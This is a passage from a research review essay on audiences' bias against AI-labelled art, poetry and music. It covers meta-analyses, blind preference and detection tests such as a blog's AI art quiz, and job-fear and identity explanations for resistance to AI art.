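| Perception | Colour, shape | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and value | Liking, beauty, awe | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Knowledge and meaning | Profundity, creativity, skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

The three groups add up to 159 effect sizes, but Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that de Rooij extracted 191. The other 32 may not have fitted any of the three groups.

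The finding that an AI label can make the same colours look duller is surprising, but it rests on only six studies. The larger effect on meaning has more support and also appears within single experiments. Bellaiche and colleagues showed 149 people 30 AI-generated paintings, randomly labelling each one as human or AI for each viewer. The label effect was −0.17 for liking, −0.22 for beauty, −0.47 for profundity and −0.61 for worth. The AI label also lowered all four ratings in a second study of 148 people.

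In that second study, the gaps in liking and beauty depended on how much of a story people could imagine in a painting and how much effort they thought it had taken. The gaps in profundity and worth depended instead on people's attitudes to AI. Liking and profundity may therefore have partly different causes, so people might come to enjoy AI pictures as much as any others and still find them shallow.

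The large effect on worth should also be interpreted with care, because a guess about a painting's price is partly a guess about what other people would pay. Lower ratings evidently do not always change what people do with their own money or time. Abel, of Bowdoin College in Maine, gave 654 people a short story with a human or AI label. The AI label lowered their ratings of the content, but people spent as long reading the story and were just as willing to pay or work to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. In one of their experiments, Raj and colleagues offered readers another text if they gave up a ten-cent bonus, and found no difference between the labels. The stakes were low, however, and curiosity about AI writing may have offset some dislike.

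De Rooij found that the label effect also varied with age, style and setting. Older people reacted more negatively than younger ones, which he interprets as a possible generational shift. That interpretation is uncertain, because Bellaiche and colleagues found no relation with age in their first study, and younger adults objected more in Pew's 2025 poll. If de Rooij compared the average ages of whole samples, as meta-analysts usually do, the older samples may also have differed from the younger ones in ways other than age.

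The effect of style on the gap between ratings of works labelled as human-made and as AI-made has not been consistent. For pictures of recognisable things, the gap in meaning was smaller than for abstract pictures, but the gap in emotional response was larger. Bellaiche and colleagues' first study found a wider gap in profundity for recognisable subjects, but their second found no reliable difference between the styles.

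De Rooij found stronger evidence of bias in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. A person rating pictures on a screen may have little besides the label to judge by, whereas a gallery visitor can also respond to a work's size and surroundings. Raj et al. and Bellaiche et al. both recruited online, so their figures may overstate how much a label matters in a museum.

### Is AI art marked down or human art marked up?

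A difference in ratings between works labelled as AI-made and works labelled as human-made does not show which label causes it. Bellaiche and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that what they call an anti-AI bias could equally be called a pro-human bias.

An experiment in Germany in May 2023 tried to tell the two apart. The researchers showed the same 20 AI-generated images to 952 people who were representative of the country's internet users in age, gender, education and income. One group read that AI had made all the images, and another read that human artists had. Two further groups saw a mixture, with ten images under each label, and the researchers swapped the labels between these groups. The average ratings for attractiveness were:

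| What people saw | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Only one kind of label | 3.98 | 3.91 |
| Mixed labels, first comparison | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| Mixed labels, second comparison | 4.37 | 4.08 |

When each person saw only one kind of label, the two groups' ratings hardly differed. When people saw both, they rated images with a human label 0.17 to 0.26 standard deviations higher than those with an AI label. Human-labelled images scored higher than they had when people saw only one kind of label, while scores for AI-labelled images did not change significantly. Answers about whether people would buy the images followed the same pattern. On this evidence, comparing the two raises people's ratings of human art rather than lowering their ratings of AI art.

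Six experiments with 2,965 Americans, run between 2017 and 2023, support the second half of that conclusion. In three of them, people rated a painting labeled human-made more highly when the previous painting was labeled AI-made than when both were labeled human-made. The increase was not significantly larger among people with more artistic experience or more anxiety about AI, so a personal stake probably does not explain it.

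But in two experiments from the same series, both with representative samples, people judged the first painting they saw to be less creative and less valuable if it had an AI label, before they had anything to compare it with. In one of these experiments, the label cut the estimated price by 62%. These results contradict the claim that AI art loses nothing from the label. Participants in Raj and colleagues' experiments also read under only one label, and they still gave lower ratings when that label was AI.

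The German result is also imprecise. The groups that saw only one kind of label differed by 0.06 standard deviations in their ratings of attractiveness, but the margin of error includes a penalty of up to 0.25, about the average in Raj and colleagues' experiments, so the two findings do not conflict. Most likely, an AI label lowers ratings somewhat by itself, and direct comparison widens the gap by raising the ratings of human work.

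Settling the matter fully would require a neutral baseline, which an unlabelled picture does not provide. In another of the American experiments, 415 people saw pictures with an AI label, no label, or a warning that some were AI-made. They judged pictures with an AI label to be less skilful and less expensive than unlabelled ones. But the researchers expected people to assume that unlabelled pictures were human-made, as most people in an earlier test had. As AI pictures become more common, fewer people will make that assumption. A human label could then make people value a picture more than unlabelled ones, and resistance to AI art would look more like extra appreciation of human work.

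### What an average can hide

An average label effect can be small because nearly every study finds a small effect or because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. The difference matters in research on consumers. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people, covering AI in fields from healthcare and finance to entertainment. The output of its analysis, *DESCRIPTIVE STATISTICS*, gives an average of −0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14, so consumers do on average respond less favourably to AI.

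The prediction interval answers a more practical question: what effect should we expect in a new study? It has to include the real differences between studies as well as the uncertainty about the average. In this case, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.50 around their average, so the interval is approximately:

−0.21 ± 1.97 × 0.50 ≈ −1.20 to 0.78

This range runs from a very negative reaction to AI to a clear preference for it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one in three is above zero. The average of −0.21 is therefore little help in predicting how people will respond to a particular AI product in a particular situation.

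Only 81 of the 440 effect sizes concern entertainment and lifestyle, where the average was −0.18, so the interval should not be applied directly to art. But de Rooij also found large differences between studies of visual art that his moderators could not explain, and he concluded that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art. The steady results of Raj and colleagues are compatible with his conclusion, because they used the same platform, similar texts and similar wording, which removes many of the differences that make results vary across other studies.

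Study design explains some of the variation. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average effect was −0.38 when the same people judged both AI and human alternatives and −0.19 when they did not, which supports the view that comparison widens the gap. The effect also depended on the human's expertise, with AI doing worse than experts (−0.27) but about as well as non-experts. Creative writing may be an exception, because Raj and colleagues found a penalty even when the supposed human author was only a participant in an earlier study.

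The average effect was also smaller in recent research, at −0.12 in studies from 2020 to 2023 compared with −0.42 in those from 2015 to 2019. Nobody repeated the same experiment throughout, so the difference might mean that consumers were getting used to AI or that researchers had begun to study different products. Zehnle and colleagues describe resistance as "often an artifact of how researchers study it".

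### AI as a lone artist

De Rooij's more basic objection to the experiments he combined is that many of them present AI as an independent artist, whereas artists usually treat it as a material to work with. He argues that such labels make people think of machines replacing humans, and so provoke a stronger reaction than real AI-assisted work would. Some of the wording supports his objection. Participants in two of the American experiments read that a program "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord", which is not how people use Midjourney.

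Consumer research also supports him. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.28 for AI that acts largely by itself and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for AI with limited autonomy. In polls, too, far more Americans accept AI for drafting an advertisement than for producing the finished one.

The main evidence against him comes from Raj and colleagues, whose readers penalised collaboration just as much as work by AI alone. In the last of the American experiments, 527 people on average rated a painting by an artist "collaborating" with AI above one by AI alone but below one by a person. They credited that artist with 54% of the work if they had just seen an AI painting but 37% if they had just seen a human one, so people evidently have no firm idea of what such a collaboration involves.

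This uncertainty may explain why the results differ. Raj and colleagues told readers only that someone had used an AI model to write the story. A reader could imagine a writer who asked for a few synonyms or one who typed a single request and copied out the answer. If most readers imagined the second, that would explain why they penalised both labels equally. None of these experiments described a process as involved as Paul Freeman's at the Calgary library.

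De Rooij's objection therefore limits what the experiments can show about AI-assisted work, but it applies less to AI art, where software produces most of the result. Vague labels can also be realistic. A tag on a website may indicate only that a work involved AI, and the artist may then suffer from whatever the viewer imagines. We don't yet know whether a fuller account of the artist's part would help. De Rooij has funding from the Dutch Research Council to study the bias in more realistic settings, such as galleries and museums, and to reflect more closely how artists use AI. He expected the first results in late 2026.

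## Judgements made when the origin is hidden

Most pictures, songs and texts online carry no reliable label, so people guess who made them or never ask. Tests that hide a work's origin are closer to this situation than experiments that use labels. In these tests, people often fail to recognise AI work and tend to believe that a person made the works they like best.

### Fifty pictures on a blog

In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures and asked his readers to say whether a person or AI had made each one. He called this the AI Art Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. People had made 24 of the pictures and AI had generated 26. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*

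Two years later, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the full set of answers from 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human*. Respondents judged the human pictures to be human 63% of the time and the AI pictures to be human 42% of the time, so they could only weakly tell the two apart.

Style misled many readers. Alexander had warned them that every style included both human and AI work, but his figures imply that if each style had been split evenly between the two, they would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures human, compared with 31% of the digital art. Each AI-made Impressionist picture fooled most readers. The only Impressionist picture that most readers attributed to AI was a village scene by Gauguin, which was also the only one made by a person.

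Alexander chose difficult pictures. He threw out AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands, avoided the glossy look that many people associate with AI, and left out human pictures with telltale signs such as legible writing. The 60% score therefore reflects how well people do without the obvious clues. The respondents, who read a particular blog and chose to take a long quiz, were probably more interested in AI than most people, so the general public might do worse on the same pictures.

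Some people are better than most at telling AI art from human art. Professional artists scored 66% on average, and professional artists who hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right, which is very unlikely to be luck. An artist who tried an early version of the test objected to *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a ruined gateway that Alexander liked, because its details had no logic. She complained that the ornaments resembled nothing in particular and that one column had a doorway while its counterpart did not. Viewers like her may dislike AI art partly because they see flaws that most people miss.

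### Telling AI work from human work

Newer image generators have made AI images harder to identify. US adults recognise images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found 54% accuracy when 165 people tried to tell real photographs from difficult Midjourney images, and practice helped them little. Art students may do no better. In Razak's (2026) *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, 33 high school pupils taking visual arts courses correctly identified AI pictures half the time.

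Music gives a more mixed result. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played pairs of songs to 308 listeners. Each pair contained a song by an independent artist and an AI song that a Suno user had posted on Reddit. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners who picked one as AI were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs sounded alike, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. Differences in genre probably distract listeners from the clues that matter, much as differences in style distracted the blog's readers. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music.

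Readers can do worse than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, and Brian Porter published two experiments on poetry in 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine, 1,634 people in the first experiment each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. They identified the poems correctly slightly less often than if they had guessed, because they tended to take the AI poems for human ones. Machery calls such poems "more human than human", according to Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025). Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that readers had the same difficulty with short stories.

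### What people prefer

A person who cannot identify AI pictures may still like them less. Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues tested this in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). They paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with 50 pictures in the same styles from DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator released in 2022. Without mentioning AI, they asked 127 students at an Australian university which picture in each pair they liked more. They asked a separate group of 137 which picture a computer had generated.

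The students preferred the AI pictures, with an effect size of 0.48. This figure compares each person's share of AI choices with 50%, so it cannot be compared with the label effects from earlier experiments. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the students chose the AI picture more than half the time. The second group detected the AI pictures slightly better than chance, with an effect size of 0.31. The AI pictures that the first group liked most were also the easiest for the second group to detect, so some visible quality apparently both pleased people and made the pictures easier to identify as AI.

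The study's design may have favoured the AI pictures. Van Hees and colleagues excluded famous paintings, cropped the pictures to squares and showed them at 200 by 200 pixels, which hides brushwork and texture. They also removed AI pictures that did not fit the intended style. But Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, also found that people liked a set of AI images more than a set of human ones without being able to tell them apart.

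The students in the Australian experiment had no reason to think about AI, which is a strength because suspicion alone may lower ratings. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) played AI songs to three groups. People who thought they were hearing film soundtracks gave an average rating of 3.18 out of 5. People who knew that AI had made the songs gave 2.88, and people who had to guess whether each song was human or AI gave 2.87. The differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for listeners' attitudes to AI and other traits, so the result is tentative. It suggests that tests which ask people to identify AI work may underestimate how much they would like the same work in ordinary circumstances.

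In Porter and Machery's second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems. The group told nothing about who wrote them gave the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for overall quality and the human poems 4.18. According to a press release from Nature Asia, Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the AI poems more direct and easier to understand. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, judged the poems much more harshly. Both may be right, since an undemanding poem that pleases a casual reader can bore someone who knows poetry well.

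Training in creative writing changes what readers prefer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. When the models were given instructions and examples, the 28 readers with creative writing training preferred the human writing by a wide margin, while the 516 college-educated general readers tended to prefer the AI excerpts.

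The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works. After this training, expert readers had a 58% chance of choosing the AI excerpt for quality, and general readers had a 70% chance. The extra training had removed many of the clichés that put the experts off, so their resistance to AI prose depended largely on how the AI wrote, at least in short passages.

Some popular reports overstate the preference for AI writing. In a 2026 New York Times quiz, 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred AI passages to ones by well-known authors, according to SmarterX. The results for each pair, listed in *Problems with AI prose*, show that AI won clearly only in science writing, where 65% preferred it to Carl Sagan. It still came remarkably close to a tie with Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin, Hilary Mantel and Elizabeth Bishop, receiving between 44% and 50% against each.

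### People credit their favourites to humans

After judging the 50 pictures, Alexander's readers named their favourite. Chen and colleagues examined the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its origin. Of these, 76.6% judged their favourite to be human-made, while other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time.

Chen and colleagues ruled out two possible explanations for that gap, that some people call nearly everything human and that popular pictures look human to everyone. They held the person and the picture fixed, in effect predicting each answer from how often that person said "human" and how often everyone said it about that picture.

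Suppose respondents call 52% of all pictures human, and Anna calls 40% of them human, which makes her 12 points more sceptical than average. *Rooftops*, an AI picture, convinces only 30% of respondents, 22 points below average. The prediction for Anna and *Rooftops* is then:

52 − 12 − 22 = 18%

Anna can only answer "human" or "AI", so her answer alone shows little. But if 100 people like her named *Rooftops* as their favourite and 40 of them called it human, that share would be 22 points above the prediction. Across the real respondents, the average excess was 22.1 points.

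For all 50 pictures, the people who liked a picture best were more likely than everyone else to think a human had made it. The gap was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). Even for *Ancient Gate*, which hardly anyone thought was human-made, 22% of the people who liked it best thought so, compared with 9% of everyone else. The pattern was as strong among people who said they looked for technical errors, such as wrong numbers of fingers, as among people who said they judged good art to be human-made.

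Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the 230 people from Porter and Machery's experiment who had to guess who wrote each poem. Each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of calling it human. Since the AI poems received higher ratings on average, readers' enjoyment tended to mislead them about who wrote the poems.

### Why liking and belief go together

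Believing that a person made a picture may make it more enjoyable, as experiments with labels suggest. If so, the link between belief and enjoyment should be strongest among people who dislike AI art. It was 24.8 points among the most negative respondents and 16.6 among the most positive. The poetry data also fit this explanation. Readers rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI. Ratings differed by a similar amount, 0.81 points, when the researchers named a poet or an AI program as the author.

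Liking a work could also lead people to believe that a human made it. Someone who thinks that art requires a feeling mind may take being moved as evidence of a human creator, which Chen and colleagues call the "beauty-is-human" inference. This would explain why the link between liking and belief remained substantial among people who admire AI art, and why it appeared in the poetry experiment, where readers rated each poem before guessing its author. But those readers may already have suspected who wrote a poem when they rated it. Few respondents described such reasoning. Words like "beautiful", "soul" or "creative" appeared in only 1.7% of their explanations for the pictures, although 80% of the explanations that used such words accompanied a "human" answer.

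Another possible explanation is that something about a picture makes a viewer both like it and think a human made it. For example, a person might love a famous painting and also know who painted it. The data largely rule out this kind of recognition, because the link was just as strong among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. They don't rule out a more personal impression, such as sensing a purpose behind a particular scene, which could have the same effect.

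People may also want their answers to be consistent. A respondent who dislikes AI art might feel more comfortable naming a picture as a favourite after saying that a human made it. The wish to be consistent could affect answers whichever question came first, so neither dataset can rule it out.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the first two explanations. Researchers would use something unrelated to put people in a good mood, then remind only some of them of its cause. If people treat pleasure as evidence of a human maker, those reminded should rely on it less when guessing who or what made a work. If belief drives liking, the reminder should change little. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is most plausible that both effects occur and reinforce each other.

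### Disliking AI art and choosing it anyway

Alexander also asked respondents for their opinion of AI art "on an artistic level", from 1 for the most negative to 5 for the most positive. Chen and colleagues compared these opinions with people's favourites:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite was AI-made | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Believed their AI-made favourite was human | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
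| Favourite was AI-made and they believed it human | 37% | 41% | 38% | 39% | 34% |

Nearly half of the group most negative about AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite when they did not know its origin. AI had made 52% of the pictures, so the group chose AI favourites slightly less often than random picking would produce. Their opinion therefore corresponded to a modest difference in taste. Alexander's conclusion that even people who loathed AI art preferred it when the origin was hidden slightly overstates the result.

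Most of the strongly negative respondents who chose an AI picture did not realise that AI had made it. Only about one in ten of the most negative respondents chose an AI picture while believing it was AI-made, compared with about a quarter of the most positive. The negative group tended to choose AI pictures that looked human-made to everyone. When people in both groups chose the same AI picture as their favourite, the most negative were also 8.9 points more likely than the most positive to believe a human had made it, although they were slightly more accurate across the whole test.

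Critics object that none of this measures a response to art. The writer Max Read argued in his newsletter that the test measures reactions to image files without their context, a point Lantz takes up in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*. The missing context seriously limits what the test can show about museums, but matters less for social media, where people usually see pictures as small files from strangers.

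Liking an AI picture also doesn't prove that someone's objection to AI art is insincere, since a person can dislike most AI pictures but love a few. Alexander suggests that some respondents were tired of wading through bad AI images, which he had deliberately left out. Their complaint is about quality, so it could soften if they saw more good AI pictures.

People who object to how AI art is made could react differently on learning that AI made a work they had chosen. The test did not measure how many respondents had such objections, because Alexander asked them to set aside questions such as whether AI plagiarises artists. A respondent could therefore rate AI art highly as art and still think it wrong to make or buy it.

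## Economic anxiety, identity and moral objection as causes

People who enjoy an AI picture and still object to it must have a reason other than how it looks. Researchers have proposed three reasons: AI threatens jobs, it undermines people's sense of what makes humans special, and companies trained it unfairly on artists' work. Many artists fear for their work, but audiences' fears for their own jobs are only weakly linked to lower ratings. People who think only humans can be creative lower their ratings more when art is labelled as AI-made, though apparently not because they feel threatened. The moral objection has the best experimental support, since people who learn how image generators work find AI art less acceptable, though it is unclear whether they also like it less.

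### Correlates, mediators and causes

If people who worry about AI taking jobs give lower ratings to pictures with an AI label, that correlation alone does not show why. Worry might lower the ratings, a disappointing picture might make people more hostile to AI, or a general dislike of technology might produce both the worry and the low ratings.

A cause is something that would change the ratings if we changed it and nothing else. The most reliable way to test for a cause is to assign it at random. Label experiments randomly assign the AI label, so they show that it lowers ratings, but they don't show why it does.

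A mediator is a step between a cause and its result. If the AI label makes people worry about jobs, and this worry makes them rate the picture lower, then worry is a mediator. Both effects are necessary, so if the label doesn't change how much people worry about jobs, it can't lower ratings through that worry, however closely worry and ratings correlate.

Worry about jobs could still be what psychologists call a moderator, meaning that people who were anxious before the experiment might react more strongly to the same label. Researchers usually measure moderators instead of changing them, so the stronger reaction could come from something else that sets anxious people apart.

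### What artists fear and have lost

For *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 459 artists between March and September 2023. They recruited about half through social media, flyers and emails and the rest through a commercial survey panel, so the sample may not represent artists in general. Of the respondents, 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, 45% agreed that the models are a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both. Artists who saw a threat were therefore only somewhat less likely than respondents overall to see the models as positive (about 35% compared with 45%).

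Artists under 30 were more likely to see AI as a threat, while artists who had used it in their work were less likely to see it that way. Using the tools may have reassured them, or less worried artists may have been more willing to try them.

A larger survey in late 2025 found the same mixture of use and distrust. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, a nonprofit at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed more than 2,000 arts and design graduates from over 100 American colleges and universities. According to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026), 90% were sceptical about AI output. Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* reports that 52% already used AI in their work, so at least 42% must have been both sceptics and users.

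The scepticism behind the 90% figure also covered copyright, privacy and the environment, so the figure is not a measure of job fears. Some graduates in the project's documentary did fear for their work. A motion graphics designer was certain that he would lose his job. Another artist described a client who sent her an AI-generated image and asked her to recreate it in her own style, which left her with the commission but less to invent.

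More than half of the British novelists in a survey published in November 2025 thought AI could end their careers, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

Artists' fears of losing work or income to AI are easier to document than actual losses. Almost half of the UK illustrators surveyed by their trade association said they had lost work to AI, but American earnings data do not yet show a broad fall in artists' incomes. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025) uses data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to generative AI. If AI had cut incomes, the more exposed occupations should have fallen behind after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but Makridis reports little evidence of this in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*.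 The estimated effects on earnings are slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields*.

These results do not refute the illustrators' claims. The study measures exposure by how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with, a measure that suits writers better than people who draw. Its data end in 2024, before the newest image and video generators came out. An occupation's average income can also hold steady while some of its members lose their regular clients.

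### The Hollywood strikes

The best-known labour dispute over generative AI began on 2 May 2023, when Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. It also wanted to stop them from treating AI text as source material, which would have let a studio generate a rough story and pay a writer the lower rate for adapting it. The guild wanted to keep its members' scripts out of AI training data as well. The studios at first offered only yearly meetings about technology.

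The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined the strike on 14 July and stayed out for 118 days. Its main concern about AI was digital replicas, which let a studio reuse an actor's face or voice without calling the actor back to work.

Under the writers' settlement, AI output cannot count as source material or reduce a writer's credit. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated text. The guild did not win the ban on AI training it had sought and only reserved the right to argue that such training was prohibited. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. A producer who wants to replace a human actor with a wholly synthetic one must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

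The writers accepted AI in scriptwriting as long as they controlled its use and kept their pay and credit. Economic threat explains this better than a belief that AI has no place in art. But unions exist to negotiate pay and working conditions, so judging members' feelings by union demands probably overstates the role of money.

When reports about the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood appeared in September 2025, SAG-AFTRA raised all three objections, complaining that its makers had used stolen performances, that it would put actors out of work and that it devalued human artistry. The disputes may have spread concern as well as reflecting it. *AI is Taking Over the World* (2026), a study of creative workers, suggests that worries about AI may be especially common in American creative industries after these high-profile negotiations.

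### Do audiences' job fears lower their ratings?

Audiences have reason to worry about their own jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If such fears make people resist AI art, resistance could grow in any wave of layoffs, even one that doesn't affect artists.

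The most direct test comes from Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*. They divided 470 Americans at random into three groups. Two groups saw a picture that someone had made with Midjourney: a woman in a street, a river among fields or a castle in the clouds. One of these groups read that AI had generated it, and the other that it was by Mika J. Baker, an invented artist born in 1956. The third group saw no picture. The first two groups rated the picture, and then all three answered questions about AI and about careers in the arts. The averages, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

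| | Human label | AI label | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of the picture | 4.93 | 4.32 | – |
| AI as a threat to jobs and welfare | 4.50 | 4.59 | 4.55 |
| AI as a threat to human identity | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.78 |
| Support for careers in the arts | 5.89 | 5.63 | 5.47 |

The AI label lowered appreciation, with an effect size of −0.47, but had no statistically significant effect on either kind of threat. The label therefore did not lower appreciation by making people fear for jobs, or that effect was too small for this experiment to detect. Seeing one picture may not be enough to change fears formed over months of news.

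Among those who saw the AI label, people who already considered AI a greater threat to jobs and welfare appreciated the picture less. The correlation was −0.25 in the paper's text and −0.28 in its table, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one. Among people who saw the human label, the paper found no such link. This is what one would expect if job fears made people harsher towards AI art in particular.

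However, the link is weak. Squaring the correlation shows that fear can account for only 6% to 8% of the variation in ratings. People also answered the threat questions after rating the picture, so enjoying an AI picture may have made AI seem less dangerous.

Part of the link may come from a broader attitude to AI. People who accepted AI as an artist liked the AI-labelled picture more (a correlation of 0.49) and saw less threat to jobs and welfare (−0.31). With these figures we can estimate how strong the link between threat and appreciation would be among people who accept AI as an artist equally:

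(−0.28 − 0.49 × −0.31) / √((1 − 0.49²) × (1 − 0.31²)) ≈ −0.15

The result is about half the original correlation and, with 157 people, just short of statistical significance. Starting from −0.25 instead gives −0.12. This calculation may remove too much of the correlation, because fear for jobs could make someone refuse to call AI an artist. Still, given this result, we can confidently attribute only a little of the resistance to audiences' job fears.

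Sympathy for artists is a plausible motive that researchers have hardly tested. Malecki and colleagues provide indirect evidence, having asked people about artistic careers, for example whether a person who wants to become an artist should go for it. If people marked AI pictures down out of loyalty to artists, those who most supported artistic careers should have rated the AI-labelled picture lower, but support and ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Among people who saw the human label, the correlation was 0.20, meaning that supporters of artistic careers rated the picture a little higher. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

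People who saw the picture by "Mika J. Baker" also supported careers in the arts more than people who saw nothing. Malecki and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. It suggests that seeing work credited to a named artist may increase goodwill towards artists, even when the artist does not exist. However, encouraging someone to become an artist is different from worrying about what AI will do to them, so a proper test would need to ask about that worry directly.

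### Feelings about technology in general

In a Finnish survey, neither income nor having a job predicted how positively people felt about AI creating art, either by itself or with a person. Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023), in *AI as an Artist?*, questioned 828 adults in early summer 2021 and again a year later. Employment status is a poor substitute for asking about job fears, though, because secure and anxious employees both count as employed. Both rounds also took place before ChatGPT's release, when few people had used a generator or lost work to one.

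The survey instead tested self-determination theory, the idea that people need to feel in control of what they do (autonomy), capable of doing it (competence) and connected to others (relatedness). Respondents rated how far new technologies met each need, on scales from 3 to 21. For example, they said whether technology gave them more opportunities to interact with others and whether they could influence how they used it.

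Latikka and colleagues surveyed the same Finns twice, so they could compare people with each other and also track how each person changed. People who scored five points higher than others on relatedness were about 0.6 points more positive about AI creating art, on a scale from 1 to 7. When someone's own relatedness score rose by five points between the surveys, their attitude became about 0.2 points more positive. For autonomy, the corresponding figures were 0.3 and 0.25. Competence made no detectable difference.

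The within-person results are stronger evidence because stable traits, such as a lifelong dislike of gadgets, cannot explain why one person's answers change. But a good experience with a new app could improve someone's view of both technology and AI art, and Latikka and colleagues warn against inferring causation from two surveys.

If the link is causal, some resistance to AI art has little to do with art. People who feel that technology isolates them or is beyond their control may object to an AI painting for the same reasons they object to a self-service checkout. The competence result also suggests that teaching people to use AI tools would not be enough to win them over. But the Finns were particularly reluctant about AI in art and culture, rating its use there at 3.5 out of 7 in 2022, compared with an average of 4.2 for other fields. Only political decision-making scored significantly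 lower than art and culture.

### The belief that only humans create

In *Defending humankind* (2023), Kobe Millet and three colleagues proposed that AI art threatens people's view of humanity. Many people regard artistic creativity as one of the last things that set humans apart. On this account, they protect that view by denying that AI works are creative.

The four experiments behind the proposal involved 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less when it had an AI label. They also found it less creative and felt less awe. The effects were stronger among people who believed creativity is uniquely human.

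The loss of awe may do more than lower ratings. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes research by White and Ponce de Leon in which reduced awe weakened art's power to connect people morally and emotionally.

The belief that creativity is uniquely human is a moderator in these experiments, while lower perceived creativity and reduced awe are mediators. None of these variables measures threat. Someone who thinks that only humans can create will conclude that an AI picture is not creative, just as someone who thinks champagne must come from Champagne will refuse the name to a sparkling wine from elsewhere. Neither needs to feel under attack to reach that conclusion. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the belief matters than that people are defending themselves.

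### A belief without a feeling of threat

The idea of self-defence conflicts with Raj and colleagues' finding that identity threat did not explain the penalty for AI writing. Malecki and colleagues found similar results for pictures. The AI label did not increase identity threat, and people who felt more of this threat did not rate the AI-labelled picture significantly lower.

If people defend the boundary between humans and machines, they should object more to an AI with human traits. Raj and colleagues expected this backlash. The *Online Appendix* to the writing experiments reports an extra penalty when they gave the AI a name, a gender and a portrait, but the penalty disappeared in two repeat tests.

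The researchers also had some readers start with an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. The article should have alarmed people who felt protective of human uniqueness, but it did not increase the penalty for AI writing.

The same experiment shows why a mediator may not be a cause. In several of the other writing experiments, the penalty disappeared once the researchers controlled for how emotionally capable readers thought the author was. This suggests that readers mark AI writing down because they think AI cannot feel. If so, the article should have reduced the penalty, since it had raised people's opinion of AI's emotional abilities in earlier testing, but it did not do so among the 1,526 readers. Perhaps the article changed their opinion too little, or perhaps disliking AI writing leads readers to think that AI cannot feel.

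Malecki and colleagues cite two experiments, published in 2024 by Gabbiadini's research team, in which music and pictures with an AI label increased identity threat, although other studies found no change. So the first step in a mediation, from AI art to identity threat, may occur under some conditions. The experiments that looked for the second step, from threat to lower ratings, have not found it.

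These results can be reconciled with *Defending humankind* because a person can be certain that machines do not create without feeling threatened by them. The studies also used different art forms, and people may be more protective of painting and music than of short stories.

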